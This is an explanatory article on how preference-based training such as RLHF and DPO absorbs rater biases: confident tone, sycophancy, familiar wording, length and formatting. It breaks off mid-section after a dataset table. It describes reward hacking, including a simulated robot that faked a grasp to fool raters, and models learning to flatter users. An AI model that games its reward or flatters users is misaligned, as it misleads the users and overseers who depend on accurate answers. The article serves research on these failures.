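# How preference-based training captures rater biases instead of the qualities raters intend

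## What does preference-based training learn from?

In preference-based training, a rater (a person or an AI model) compares two answers to the same request and picks the better one. Developers collect many thousands of these picks and train an AI model to give the kind of answer raters pick. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a separate reward model learns to predict human raters' picks, and developers use its scores to train the main model. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, used RLHF for its InstructGPT models in 2022, and the method has since become a standard stage in building chat assistants.

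Comparisons are attractive because most people can say which of two answers helped more, even though nobody can write down a formula for a helpful answer. They are also easier to give than scores. In early trials for *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) found that people struggled to give consistent, fine-grained absolute scores, and that comparisons were almost as useful as scores in synthetic tasks.

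Developers ask raters to judge answers on an intended quality, such as correctness or helpfulness. Raters may also systematically favor answers for some other trait, such as length or flattery. This tendency is called rater bias, and a model trained on the raters' choices can learn it along with the intended quality.

### From a choice to a score

The modern form of the method dates from 2017, when Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained simulated robots and programs that played Atari games on human choices between video clips one or two seconds long (*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*). Raters typically took three to five seconds per choice. A simulated robot learned to do backflips from 900 choices, collected in less than an hour. Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to language models two years later.

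*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the full training sequence for a general assistant, InstructGPT. The researchers started from GPT-3, a language model that had learned only to continue text, and hired about 40 contractors, who wrote example answers. A first round of training on about 13,000 prompts taught GPT-3 to imitate these answers. Raters then ranked sets of four to nine answers to the same prompt. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs, and each pair counts as one choice. The researchers used rankings on about 33,000 prompts to train the reward model, a language model whose last layer is replaced so that it outputs a single number for an answer instead of predicting the next word.

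Raters supply no numbers, only wins and losses, so the scores need a rule that ties them to choices. The usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians have used since the 1950s. It assumes that the probability of choosing one answer over another depends only on the difference between their scores. With r(A) for the score of answer A:

P(A chosen over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

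Rearranged, the formula gives the score gap as the natural logarithm of the odds. If raters choose A over B 75% of the time, the odds are 3 to 1 and the gap is ln 3, about 1.10. An even split gives a gap of zero, and a 90% majority gives ln 9, about 2.20. The predictions depend only on the gaps, so adding five points to every answer's score would not change them. Ouyang and colleagues therefore shifted their scores so that the contractors' example answers averaged zero.

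To fit the scores, developers penalise the reward model on each recorded choice. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the response the rater chose. For the pair with the 75% majority, the average penalty is 0.69 if the model gives the majority's choice a probability of 50%, 0.79 if it gives 95%, and 0.56, the lowest possible, if it gives exactly 75%. The best score gap therefore reproduces how often raters chose A, whatever their reasons.

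Preference data records which option a rater chose, but not why. In the experiments of Christiano and colleagues, each entry contained two clips and a mark for the preferred one. For a language model, an entry contains the prompt, the winning answer and the losing answer. Suppose somebody asks whether cooked rice keeps in the freezer, and both answers are right, but A has five neat bullet points and B is one sentence. One rater picks A because the extra storage advice is useful, another picks it because it looks like more work, and a third picks it at random. All three choices produce the same entry. A reward model fitted to many such entries will learn to reward any trait that helps predict the winner. A trait that helps predict the winner but isn't part of the intended quality is called a spurious feature.

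### From scores to a trained model

The model in training is known as the policy, because mathematically it is a probability distribution over possible answers to a prompt. In the last stage it writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Developers add a penalty for straying from the starting model. They measure the distance by the KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they part. The policy then maximises

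average reward − (1/β) × KL divergence from the starting model

where β is the optimisation strength: the larger it is, the harder the push towards high reward. Many papers put β in front of the penalty instead, so that a larger β in their formulas means a weaker push. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, a study of summaries of Reddit posts, give two purposes for the penalty. It stops the policy from collapsing onto a single type of answer, and it keeps the answers close to those on which the reward model has trained.

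In the exact solution to this objective, which real training only approximates, an answer's new probability is proportional to its starting probability multiplied by exp(β × reward). Suppose the starting model gives A and B equally often, and A's reward is 1.10 higher than B's. At β = 1, the trained policy gives A three times as often as B, which matches the ratio in the raters' choices. At β = 2, it gives A nine times as often. A moderate majority among raters can therefore become a very strong tendency in the model. If training optimises the reward strongly enough, the reward may keep rising while the intended quality falls, which is called overoptimisation.

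Direct preference optimisation (DPO) reaches the same objective without a separate reward model or a reinforcement learning loop. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) rearranged the objective's exact solution to give the reward. An answer's reward equals 1/β times the logarithm of its new probability divided by its starting probability, plus a term that is the same for all answers to a prompt. Bradley-Terry uses only differences between rewards, so the shared term cancels, and developers can fit the policy directly to the recorded choices, using its own probabilities to replace the scores. Each update makes the winning answer more likely and the losing one less likely, with the greatest weight on pairs that the policy still orders wrongly. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) credits DPO with simpler and more stable training. But DPO still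 learns from the same kind of choices under the same Bradley-Terry assumption, and the policy contains an implicit reward model that can absorb rater bias just as a separate one can.

### The rating gap and the learning gap

A policy can score well and still lack the intended quality for two reasons, which need different fixes. Raters may choose something other than the intended quality (the rating gap), or the reward model may fail to match what raters choose (the learning gap). Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) make the same distinction in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They studied the mismatch between a reward model and the labels it trains on, and said their main limitation was leaving out the mismatch between the labels and "the actual human intent".

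The clearest example of a rating gap comes from the 2017 research. OpenAI's announcement of that work, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object but learned instead to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it appeared to raters to be holding it. The raters judged in good faith, but they saw a flat image with little sense of depth, in which the fake grasp looked like a real one. The researchers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which let raters estimate distance. OpenAI reported the case as an anecdote, with an animation and no measurements. Without the lines, thousands more choices from the same camera would only have reinforced the reward model's high scores for the fake grasp.

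The same reasoning holds for answers in text. Suppose raters compare pairs of equally correct answers, one of which flatters the user, and choose the flattering one 75% of the time. The intended score gap is zero. From 20 choices, a developer would get only a rough estimate of the raters' rate, anywhere from about 56% to 94%. From 2,000 choices, the range shrinks to roughly 73% to 77%. The extra data reduces sampling error, but the estimate settles near 75%, which corresponds to a score gap of 1.10 in favour of flattery. It doesn't move towards 50% because the new raters have the same leaning as the old ones.

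Christiano and colleagues assumed that raters answer at random 10% of the time. Random errors bring every majority closer to an even split without changing which answer is ahead, so enough data will still recover the ranking. A bias that raters share can reverse the ranking, and collecting more data will then reinforce the reversed ranking.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a version of this point for sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy. They assume a reward model with unlimited capacity, fitted to unlimited rater choices, which rules out sampling error. If the raters' choices follow the Bradley-Terry rule, this model scores agreeing with a user's false belief above correcting it, on average, if and only if the raters' average log odds favour agreement. No developer has such a reward model, but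 the idealisation strengthens the argument because it shows that the raters' bias would remain even if the learning had no faults.

Gao and colleagues provide evidence that more data narrows the learning gap. To avoid the cost of human raters, they used one large reward model to label comparisons and trained smaller reward models on those labels. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the smaller models did hardly better than chance. Above that number, all of them improved as the data grew. The experiment has no rating gap, because it defines true quality as the large model's score.

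Collecting more comparisons is not enough to close even the learning gap. Raters' choices may not fit any single score, and training moves the policy towards answers unlike those in the original comparisons, so the reward model has little data on them. Ziegler and colleagues encountered this second problem when they trained models to summarise Reddit posts. They trained one policy with a reward model that they kept retraining on raters' choices between the policy's newest summaries, and another with a reward model trained only on the starting model's summaries. Raters preferred the first policy 71% of the time.

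In the same project, summarisers trained on 60,000 comparisons became what Ziegler and colleagues called "smart copiers", which lifted whole sentences from the source text. Raters preferred these summaries to ones written by people. The researchers suspected that some raters were checking for copied sentences as a quick test of accuracy. They warned that using the same pool of raters to evaluate the finished model is "perilous", because high marks then show only that training has fitted the model to those raters.

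### How often raters agree

Agreement rates roughly indicate how consistent preference judgments are. In the 2019 project, the researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time when choosing the best of four texts, where guessing would give 25%. They agreed with their hired raters on only 38% of choices about sentiment and 46% of choices about summaries. Stiennon and colleagues responded by training raters closely, answering their questions in a shared chat room and tracking how often their choices matched the researchers'. The raters then agreed with the researchers as often as the researchers agreed with one another on choices between two summaries.

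Later figures cover other kinds of material. *HREF* (2024), a benchmark for following instructions, used 16 raters who had passed a qualifying test. For *GDPval* (2025), a benchmark of professional tasks, experts compared work from their own occupation, averaging over an hour per comparison. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) includes a study in which people judged which of two arguments was more persuasive.

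| Study | Material | Who agreed with whom | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | Summaries | Raters with researchers | 77% ± 2 |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Summaries | Researchers with each other | 73% ± 4 |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Answers to varied prompts | Raters who supplied training data | 72.6% ± 1.5 |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Answers to varied prompts | Raters who supplied none | 77.3% ± 1.3 |
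| *HREF* | Answers in 11 categories of instruction | Raters with each other | 67% |
| *GDPval* | Professional work | Experts with each other | 71% |
| *STATe-of-Thoughts* | Persuasive arguments | Raters with each other | 56% |

The tasks in the table differ too much to show a trend over time, but nothing in it suggests that expertise or an hour's study eliminates disagreement. The averages also hide wide variation in agreement from one comparison to another. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) presents two pairs of summaries from the data of Stiennon and colleagues. The 22 raters split 11 to 11 on one pair and were unanimous on the other.

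The best accuracy a reward model can reach in predicting raters' choices can be somewhat higher than the rate at which raters agree with each other. If raters split 75 to 25 on a pair, two of them picked at random will agree 62.5% of the time, but a reward model that always picks the majority's choice will be right 75% of the time. The 72.6% agreement among InstructGPT's training raters therefore allows a best possible accuracy of between 73% and 84%, depending on how the disagreement is spread over the pairs. Ouyang and colleagues' reward models predicted 72.4% of the choices of raters whose data they were trained on and 69.6% of the choices of other raters. So on familiar kinds of answer, the gap between the models' accuracy and the best possible accuracy was already modest in 2022, though probably not closed.

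These percentages show how far ratings depart from the intended quality only to the extent that the researchers' own judgement can stand in for that quality. A bias that all raters share raises their agreement. If every rater preferred the longer of two equally good answers, they would agree perfectly on such pairs, and a reward model that scored answers by word count would predict their choices perfectly.

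## What do human raters reward besides quality?

Agreement rates cannot reveal a bias that all raters share, so researchers need an outside check on raters' choices to find one. Some have checked the facts themselves or used questions with known answers. Others have compared answers scored as equally correct, or used statistics to separate the effect of an answer's style from the effect of the model that wrote it. Their results suggest that raters reward a confident tone, agreement with the user, familiar wording, length and formatting, and penalise expressions of doubt. The evidence is much stronger for some of these traits than for others.

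### Confident tone

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested whether a confident tone makes people overlook mistakes. They had five language models summarise news articles, write product descriptions and answer how-to questions. Most requests began with one of four style instructions, which told the model to sound assertive and knowledgeable, to sound cautious and uncertain, to use simple language or to use complex language. Crowdworkers saw the answers without these instructions. One group marked seven kinds of error, with advice to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, and a separate group gave each answer an overall score from 1 to 5. The researchers also checked 300 of the 1,500 answers themselves to estimate the true number of errors.

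The table gives the share of answers with a factual error, leaving out refusals.

| Instruction on tone | Crowdworkers' figure | Researchers' figure |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers missed errors in every tone, and they also misjudged which tone had more. They reported errors about three times as often in cautious answers as in assertive ones, while the researchers found errors half as often in cautious answers. The researchers checked 300 answers across five versions of the prompt, or about 60 per version, so their figures are rough, and the difference between their error rates for cautious answers (12.5%) and assertive ones (24.6%) could be chance. For assertive answers, the gap between the crowdworkers' 2.2% and the researchers' 24.6% is far too wide to be chance. The researchers concede that their own marks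 are not strictly unbiased, but bias could explain that gap only if most of the errors they marked were not real.

Complex language had no clear effect of this kind. Crowdworkers reported factual errors in 5.1% of the simply worded answers and 4.4% of the complex ones, and the error rate reported by the researchers also fell, from 25.0% to 18.6%. So the crowdworkers' trust seems to have depended on how confident the answers sounded rather than how learned they sounded.

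More assertive answers also received higher overall scores, with a correlation of 0.68. Better answers may simply sound more assertive, so the correlation alone proves little. In another experiment in the same paper, on 900 answers, Hosking and colleagues estimated how much each kind of error lowered the overall score, using error marks from one group of crowdworkers and scores from another. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the score the most, and factual errors lowered it much less. Crowdworkers missed most factual errors, and even the errors that some of them noticed did little to lower the scores that others gave.

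### Expressions of doubt

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, studied hedging phrases such as "I'm not sure" and confident phrases such as "I'm certain". They compared the winning and losing answers in four published preference datasets used to train an open reward model. Hedging phrases appeared in 4.47% of the winners and 5.02% of the losers. In direct comparisons, raters chose hedged answers 9% less often than answers with neither kind of phrase, and 8% less often than answers with a confident phrase.

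However, raters did not reward added certainty. Confident phrases were also slightly more common in losing answers (2.95%) than in winning ones (2.72%), and plain answers won slightly more often than answers with confident phrases. Another experiment in the paper suggests that a plain statement already sounds certain, so adding "I'm certain" makes little difference. Twenty-five people each saw 106 difficult questions about capital cities, with only the opening words of an AI model's answer, and decided whether to rely on the answer or look it up later. They relied on plain openings such as "The answer is" nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on openings that expressed certainty. After a hedged opening, they chose to look the answer up about 90% of the time.

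Raters who cannot check an answer have some reason to prefer one without a hedge. Zhou and colleagues also gave nine models multiple-choice questions, and answers with a confident phrase were right 53% of the time, compared with 32% for hedged answers and 25% for guessing. The counts from the preference data do not control for correctness, so part of the 9% difference may reflect differences in quality. The preference does most harm when both answers are wrong, because the hedged one at least signals that it may be wrong.

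The effect in the raters' choices was small, but the reward model penalized hedged openings heavily. It gave plain openings an average score of 4.03 and hedged ones an average of −1.86.

### Agreement with the user

To find out whether raters reward sycophancy, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, analysed 15,000 pairs from a set of helpfulness comparisons that Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, had published. GPT-4 compared the two answers in each pair on 23 traits, such as which was more truthful, which was more empathetic and which came closer to the user's beliefs. The researchers then fitted a version of the Bradley-Terry model in which the score gap is a weighted sum of these differences:

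score gap between A and B = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + w₂₃d₂₃

Each d is 1 if A has more of the trait, −1 if B has more and 0 if they are tied, and each w is the weight of that trait in raters' choices. The formula uses a short list of traits that people can name, and it predicted 71.3% of choices on pairs that were not used to fit it. A reward model with 52 billion parameters, trained on the same data, did about as well, predicting about 72%.

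No trait changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points. Agreement with the user's beliefs consistently had one of the largest effects, though not always the largest, and truthfulness also helped an answer win. A change from 50% to 56% corresponds to a score gap of 0.24, much smaller than the gap of 1.10 in the earlier example, where raters chose flattery 75% of the time.

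These results are correlations, and they depend on GPT-4's judgement of each trait. Sharma and colleagues therefore ran an experiment with 266 common misconceptions. For each one, a user stated the false belief and asked for a comment, and the researchers paired an answer that corrected the user and explained why with one that agreed. To make the agreeing answer as persuasive as they could, they generated 4,096 candidates and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. Five crowdworkers without internet access judged each pair. They tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably for harder misconceptions, meaning those that Claude 2 rated more likely to be true.

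The crowdworkers in this experiment judged answers to other people's false beliefs, so they couldn't be flattered by the answers. When they chose the false answer, they probably couldn't tell a persuasive falsehood from the truth. Raters who judge replies to their own messages might do worse, since they may hold the false belief themselves.

Two papers from 2026 narrow the claim that human preferences teach models to flatter. One, *From Preference Data to Personalization*, reexamines Anthropic's data and two other collections, using a grader that considers whether the user's claim is valid. Preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common and the difference varied in size between datasets. It was often largest where agreement was appropriate. A rater who prefers agreement with a true statement is choosing accuracy, so an analysis that counts all agreement as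 sycophancy will overstate the bias.

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) compares preference data with the example answers that models imitate in the earlier stage of training. It identifies a direction in a model's internal activity that corresponds to sycophancy and measures how far each kind of data lies along it. By this measure, both kinds were more sycophantic than average, but preference data scored higher than the example answers for only one model, OLMo 3. Raters may therefore slightly favour agreement, but this may not be the main source of a model's sycophancy.

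### Familiar wording

Raters may also favour answers simply because the wording is conventional. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias. They measure how conventional an answer is by the probability that a language model gives to its text before any preference training. Their model of the reward adds this to the answer's real usefulness:

reward = true usefulness + α × log-probability of the answer + noise

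If α is above zero, the more predictable of two equally useful answers gets the higher reward.

The researchers tested this on HelpSteer, a dataset in which each answer has one rating for correctness and another for overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings and estimated α from the helpfulness ratings. The estimate was 0.57 ± 0.07 with probabilities from one language model and 0.65 ± 0.07 with another, so it depends little on the choice of model.

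But equally correct answers can differ in usefulness. Predictable text may also be clearer or better organised, so raters may be right to call it more helpful. The experiment shows that predictable wording earns higher ratings than correctness alone would explain, but not how much of the difference is bias.

Even a mild typicality bias matters for requests with many good answers, such as a request for a joke. If all the jokes are equally good, only the typicality term separates them. The exact solution to the training objective, with β as the optimisation strength, then reduces to

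new probability ∝ (starting probability)^(1 + αβ)

Suppose a model tells one joke 60% of the time and another 40% of the time. With α = 0.5 and β = 2, the exponent is 2, and the shares become 69% and 31%. With thousands of possible jokes, the few most common ones can crowd out the rest. Researchers call this loss of variety mode collapse. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that answers repeated requests for a joke about coffee with the same pun about getting mugged.

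The measured α can't be used directly in this formula because the researchers estimated it from the average log-probability per token (a word or piece of a word), while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. Also, not every model loses variety. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that a model's answers can also be more varied than the target data, depending on the model and the dataset.

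### Length and formatting

The largest body of evidence on length and formatting comes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare answers from two AI models and vote for the better one. The site ranks models by fitting a Bradley-Terry score to each from all the votes. By 2024 some rankings looked odd to the people who ran it, because the small model GPT-4o-mini did better than its reputation and the Claude models did worse. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes a correction called style control, which adds measures of style to the same regression:

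score gap = strength of model A − strength of model B + Σ (style weight × style difference)

The style measures are an answer's length and its number of headings, bold passages and lists. For each measure, the style difference is the amount in A minus the amount in B, divided by their sum and rescaled. Dividing by the sum makes the difference relative, so 20 extra tokens count for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520. Because the regression estimates all the weights together, a model's estimated strength reflects only the wins that the style measures do not explain.

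In LMSYS's regression, length had a weight of 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. If one unit is a standard deviation, as it usually is after such a rescaling, an answer one unit longer would beat an equally strong rival about 56% of the time. When LMSYS left length out, the weight for lists rose to 0.111. Much of the apparent preference for lists therefore arises because answers with lists tend to be longer.

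Controlling for both length and formatting changed some models' ranks substantially. The table shows selected ranks before and after this correction. Several models can share a rank.

| Model | All prompts | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 → 4 | 2 → 1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 → 6 | 4 → 3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 → 10 | 14 → 7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 → 11 | 4 → 11 |
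| Grok-2-mini | 6 → 18 | 5 → 13 |

Rankings also depend on which style features are controlled for. Across all prompts, controlling for length alone moved Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 14th, while controlling for formatting alone moved it to 8th. ChatGPT-4o-latest stayed first in every version of the ranking, so style doesn't explain everything that voters liked.

LMSYS warned that the analysis is observational. A model that works through a problem step by step will write a longer answer and may also reach a better one. If it does, the regression will attribute part of the real improvement to length, and the model will rank too low after the correction.

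In 2025 Arena extended the method to emoji and tone, using an AI model to sort answers into five tones, from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78%. Neutral answers lost to every tone except negative. When Arena also controlled for these traits, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, and Claude 3.7 rose. The same warning applies, because a cheerful answer may also be better.

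Chatbot Arena, later called LMArena, became Arena in January 2026. The site still hosts the method in Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang's *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*. According to Arena's *Product Changelog*, a system called AutoEvals has ranked models since July 2026 using reward models built on millions of user preferences. Voters' preference for longer answers could therefore affect a ranking even when nobody votes on the models' answers. The changelog entry does not mention a correction for style.

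### Why raters choose this way

Raters have little time for each comparison. Hosking and colleagues paid crowdworkers £0.60 to check a pair of answers for errors and £0.30 to score a pair for overall quality, which came to a median of more than £13 an hour. At that rate, a typical worker spent less than three minutes looking for seven kinds of error in two answers, and less than a minute and a half scoring their overall quality. Raters can notice tone with little effort, but checking the facts in a news summary or a set of instructions could easily take longer than that.

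The assertive tone may have made the crowdworkers less inclined to look for faults at all. In the assertive answers, they reported repetition 1.2% of the time, while the researchers reported it 10.5% of the time. Readers can spot repetition without a search engine or expertise, so a lack of time or knowledge does not explain every fault the crowdworkers missed.

First impressions have a similar effect. In some pairs, Hosking and colleagues included an answer written for a different request. Crowdworkers rightly marked it down for relevance, but they also reported more factual errors in it, even though they had been told to judge the facts regardless of the request. The researchers suspect that people form an overall opinion early and let it influence how they judge each criterion. In the same way, an answer that looks thorough could get credit for accuracy that nobody has checked.

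Psychological research may explain why raters prefer familiar wording. Zhang and colleagues cite experiments on processing fluency, in which people judged easy-to-read text more truthful and higher in quality. They also cite the mere-exposure effect, a tendency to like things more after seeing them often. If both effects carry over to comparisons between chatbots, a smooth, conventional answer will seem more accurate than an awkward one with the same facts.

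Raters also reward answers that match their own beliefs, because people are less critical of information that fits what they already think. A rater who shares a user's misconception will see nothing wrong with an answer that repeats it and will mistake a correction for an error. This bias is hard to detect by asking raters to explain their choices, since they would sincerely say they chose the more accurate answer.

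### The rater's state of mind

All of these explanations assume that raters' habits are fairly stable. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that choices may also shift with a rater's condition during the work, including mood, attention and emotional regulation. Raters who spend weeks under stress or reading distressing material might, for example, come to favour answers that offer immediate and intense emotional validation.

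The proposal depends on whether such effects cancel out. Suppose rested raters choose the more validating of two equally good answers 50% of the time, and strained raters choose it 70% of the time. If 30% of the choices come from strained raters, the overall rate is 0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 70% = 56%. More data from the same workplace would average out shifts in random directions, but it would not remove the extra six points, because the bias is shared.

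Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present this as a hypothesis and report no results yet. They give five testable predictions, thresholds for the effect size that would count, and a plan for auditing publicly available models. Most public evidence of psychological strain comes from people who label harmful content, with less from people who compare chatbot answers. The two groups may overlap if contractors move workers between tasks, but public datasets rarely record what a rater did earlier in the day, how long a shift lasted or whether it included breaks. Some of the predictions can therefore be tested only with data that companies hold.

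### Taste or error?

Some of these preferences may be matters of taste rather than errors. A numbered list makes a recipe easier to follow, a longer answer may settle the reader's next question, and someone in distress may want warmth. On Arena the voters are also the users, so if they enjoy cheerful answers, it is hard to say they are wrong. In the site's data on tone, very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time, which Arena attributes to users who ask the chatbot to make fun of them. A developer who corrected for harshness in all answers would penalise models for following those users' instructions.

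Whether a preference counts as bias depends on what the raters were asked to judge. Hosking and colleagues told one group to score answers by whatever criteria they thought important and to imagine how happy they would be as users. If those raters liked an assertive tone, that could be taste. The other group had to say whether an answer contained factual errors, and taste can't justify letting tone affect that judgment. Nor can it justify choosing a false answer about a misconception, unless the raters knew it was false and wanted it anyway. Length, formatting and familiar wording are harder to classify, because raters are usually asked for the "better" or "more helpful" answer, which could include these features.

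The objection also has limits when the raters are the users. Research cited in *From Preference Data to Personalization* found that people can prefer and trust flattering advice about their personal lives, and a developer may reasonably want a model to give them better advice than they would choose. The developer is then aiming for something other than what users immediately like, and has to state that aim and defend it.

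The most direct way to settle part of the dispute would be to hold the content of an answer fixed and change one trait. Hidden instructions on tone do this imperfectly because they can also change the content. In the experiment by Hosking and colleagues, the cautious instruction raised refusals from 3.5% to 24%, and the cautious answers tended to be shorter, with fewer claims that could be wrong. A stricter test would present the same sentences once as a paragraph and once as a list. If raters preferred the list, the preference could not come from extra information. Researchers could then measure how quickly readers find a fact in each version, to see whether the list helps them or merely looks helpful. In 2024, LMSYS named randomised trials of length and formatting as a next step.

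Another test is to give raters more time, a reminder of what to check, or the correct answer. If a preference fades, it came from something the raters had overlooked or did not know. Hosking and colleagues found that crowdworkers who had first checked answers for specific errors gave overall scores that followed those errors more closely than other crowdworkers' scores did. Inattention may therefore be part of why ordinary ratings give accuracy little weight. However, the researchers describe this effect as priming, and a checklist could also push raters to give the listed errors more weight than they think those errors deserve.

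Incentives can show that favoring confident answers is a mistake rather than a matter of taste. In a game by Zhou and colleagues, players gained a point for relying on a correct answer from an AI assistant, lost one for relying on a wrong answer and scored nothing for looking it up. They learned the result after each of 50 rounds. Twenty-five players faced an assistant that gave five confident but wrong answers during the first 20 rounds, and they relied on such answers 73% of the time. They lost a point each time they did, so this was a mistake by their own standard.

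The feedback helped only in part. In the remaining 30 rounds, where confidence was again a reliable sign of a correct answer, these players made the right decision 86% of the time, compared with 98% for a separate group whose assistant had expressed doubt about five correct answers. The game measured whether players relied on a single answer, not how they chose between two, and players misled by a confident assistant have some reason to stay wary. Still, the results suggest that showing raters their mistakes afterwards would not be enough to make them use confidence well.

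The remaining test for telling a rater's error from taste is to show raters what they missed and ask whether they stand by their choice. None of the experiments above did this. In the earlier example about freezing rice, one rater picked the answer with five bullet points because it looked like more work. That choice was an error if the rater would switch to the single sentence after learning that the extra points added nothing useful, and taste if the rater still found the bullet points easier to use. The test works less well when raters favor answers that agree with the user, because a rater who shares the user's false belief may reject the correction and stand by the choice for that reason.

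## How do biases in ratings get into the reward model?

A reward model can acquire a bias in three ways. It can copy a bias its raters have, learn to rely on a trait that raters never rewarded but that often appeared in the answers they chose, or inherit a bias from the language model it was built on. The first passes the rating gap on to the reward model. The other two belong to the learning gap, because they make the reward model depart from its raters' choices.

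Suppose raters care only about accuracy and always pick the more accurate answer, which is also the longer one in 80% of pairs. A reward model that cannot check facts can predict 80% of these choices by picking the longer answer. If it learns to do this, it will score the less accurate answer higher whenever that answer is longer, even though no rater chose an answer for its length.

Researchers can partly separate the routes by experiment. They can change one trait of an answer, then compare people's choices with the reward model's scores. If both favour the changed version, the reward model may have copied people's preference. To detect inherited biases, researchers can train two reward models on the same choices, starting from different language models. Any systematic difference between the two must come from the starting models.

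### Changing one trait at a time

Votes on ordinary answers are a poor test of bias, because a longer answer usually differs from a shorter one in other ways too. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) therefore built counterfactual pairs, two versions of an answer that differ, as far as possible, in only one trait. They studied length, structure (mainly the use of lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness (many broad claims with little detail). For the first three traits, they took 100 questions from Chatbot Arena. For sycophancy, they generated 100 questions that express an opinion, such as one asking whether modern art is just lazy compared with classical techniques. For vagueness, they used 100 questions about research on language processing, where a specific answer is clearly better.

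When a model rewrites an answer to make such a pair, it changes more than the instruction requires. GPT-4o, asked to add jargon, might also tidy the grammar or drop a caveat. Bharadwaj and colleagues therefore had it rewrite each answer twice, first to add the trait and then to take it out again. They compared the two rewrites with each other instead of with the original, so that both would contain the unrequested changes.

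This cancels only the changes that GPT-4o makes in both directions. To make an answer vague, GPT-4o had to mention a wider range of points, and to undo this, it had to explain one point in depth, so the two versions differ in content as well as vagueness. The paper's appendix gives the instruction for removing flattery in place of the one for removing structure, which looks like a copying error.

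The researchers tested four reward models using two measures. Skew is the share of pairs in which a reward model gives the higher score to the version with more of the trait. Miscalibration is the share in which it disagrees with the human majority. Both measures are necessary. If people choose the longer version in 50 of 100 pairs and the reward model scores it higher in the other 50, both have a skew of 50%, but they disagree about every pair.

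The researchers collected three human judgements on each of 100 pairs per trait and took the majority. Paid participants in the United States and the United Kingdom judged the pairs for four of the traits. Three of the paper's authors judged the pairs for vagueness because those questions required expertise. These three therefore knew what the study was testing.

The reward models scored the longer version higher in 60.1% of pairs, while people chose it in 33.7%. For jargon, the figures were 47.5% and 20.9%. The reward models also favoured the vague version in about 61% of pairs, far more often than people did. They scored the structured version higher in 89.5% of pairs, and people chose it about as often. They favoured the sycophantic version slightly less often than people, who chose it in roughly 50% of pairs. Chatbots that the researchers used as judges favoured sycophancy much more.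 The reward models' preference for structure could therefore be a copy of human taste, but the human judges did not share their preferences for length, jargon and vagueness.

Miscalibration averaged 39.4% across the five traits, ranging from about 15% for structure to above 50% for jargon and vagueness. Part of it comes from noise in the human judgements. The paper's agreement score counts a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as two thirds, so it cannot fall below 67%, and three judges voting by coin flip would average 75%. Agreement was 71.9% on length and 74.1% on sycophancy. The judges could also declare a tie, which lowers the score somewhat, but on these two traits the majority vote on any single pair was probably not much better than chance, so even an excellent reward model would often have differed from it. The skews are more trustworthy because they average over all the pairs.

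Bharadwaj and colleagues also calculated the correlation between each trait and choices on the test pairs. On average across the traits, people slightly disliked the exaggerated versions (a correlation of −0.12), while the reward models gave higher scores to responses that had them (+0.36).

### Who made the choices?

To find out where the preferences came from, Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs of answers from Skywork, the public dataset on which all four reward models had trained. When only one answer in a pair was structured, it was the chosen one 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, it was chosen 54.4% of the time. The researchers describe these as the choices of human annotators, and suggest that reward models may amplify subtle patterns in such data into much stronger preferences.

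The contrast between 65.5% and 89.5% is weaker evidence that the reward model magnifies the bias than it looks. People's choices vary, but a reward model gives the same answer the same score every time. A 65.5% majority corresponds to a score gap of 0.64, and a reward model that had learned exactly this gap would score the structured version higher in 100% of otherwise equal pairs. Skew measures only how often that version scores higher, regardless of the margin.

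The word "human" is a larger problem. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) assembled the collection, and *Skywork-Reward* lists who labelled each part.

| Source of the choice | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM, an earlier reward model | 59,539 | 73% |
| GPT-4 | 8,504 | 10% |
| People | 13,930 | 17% |

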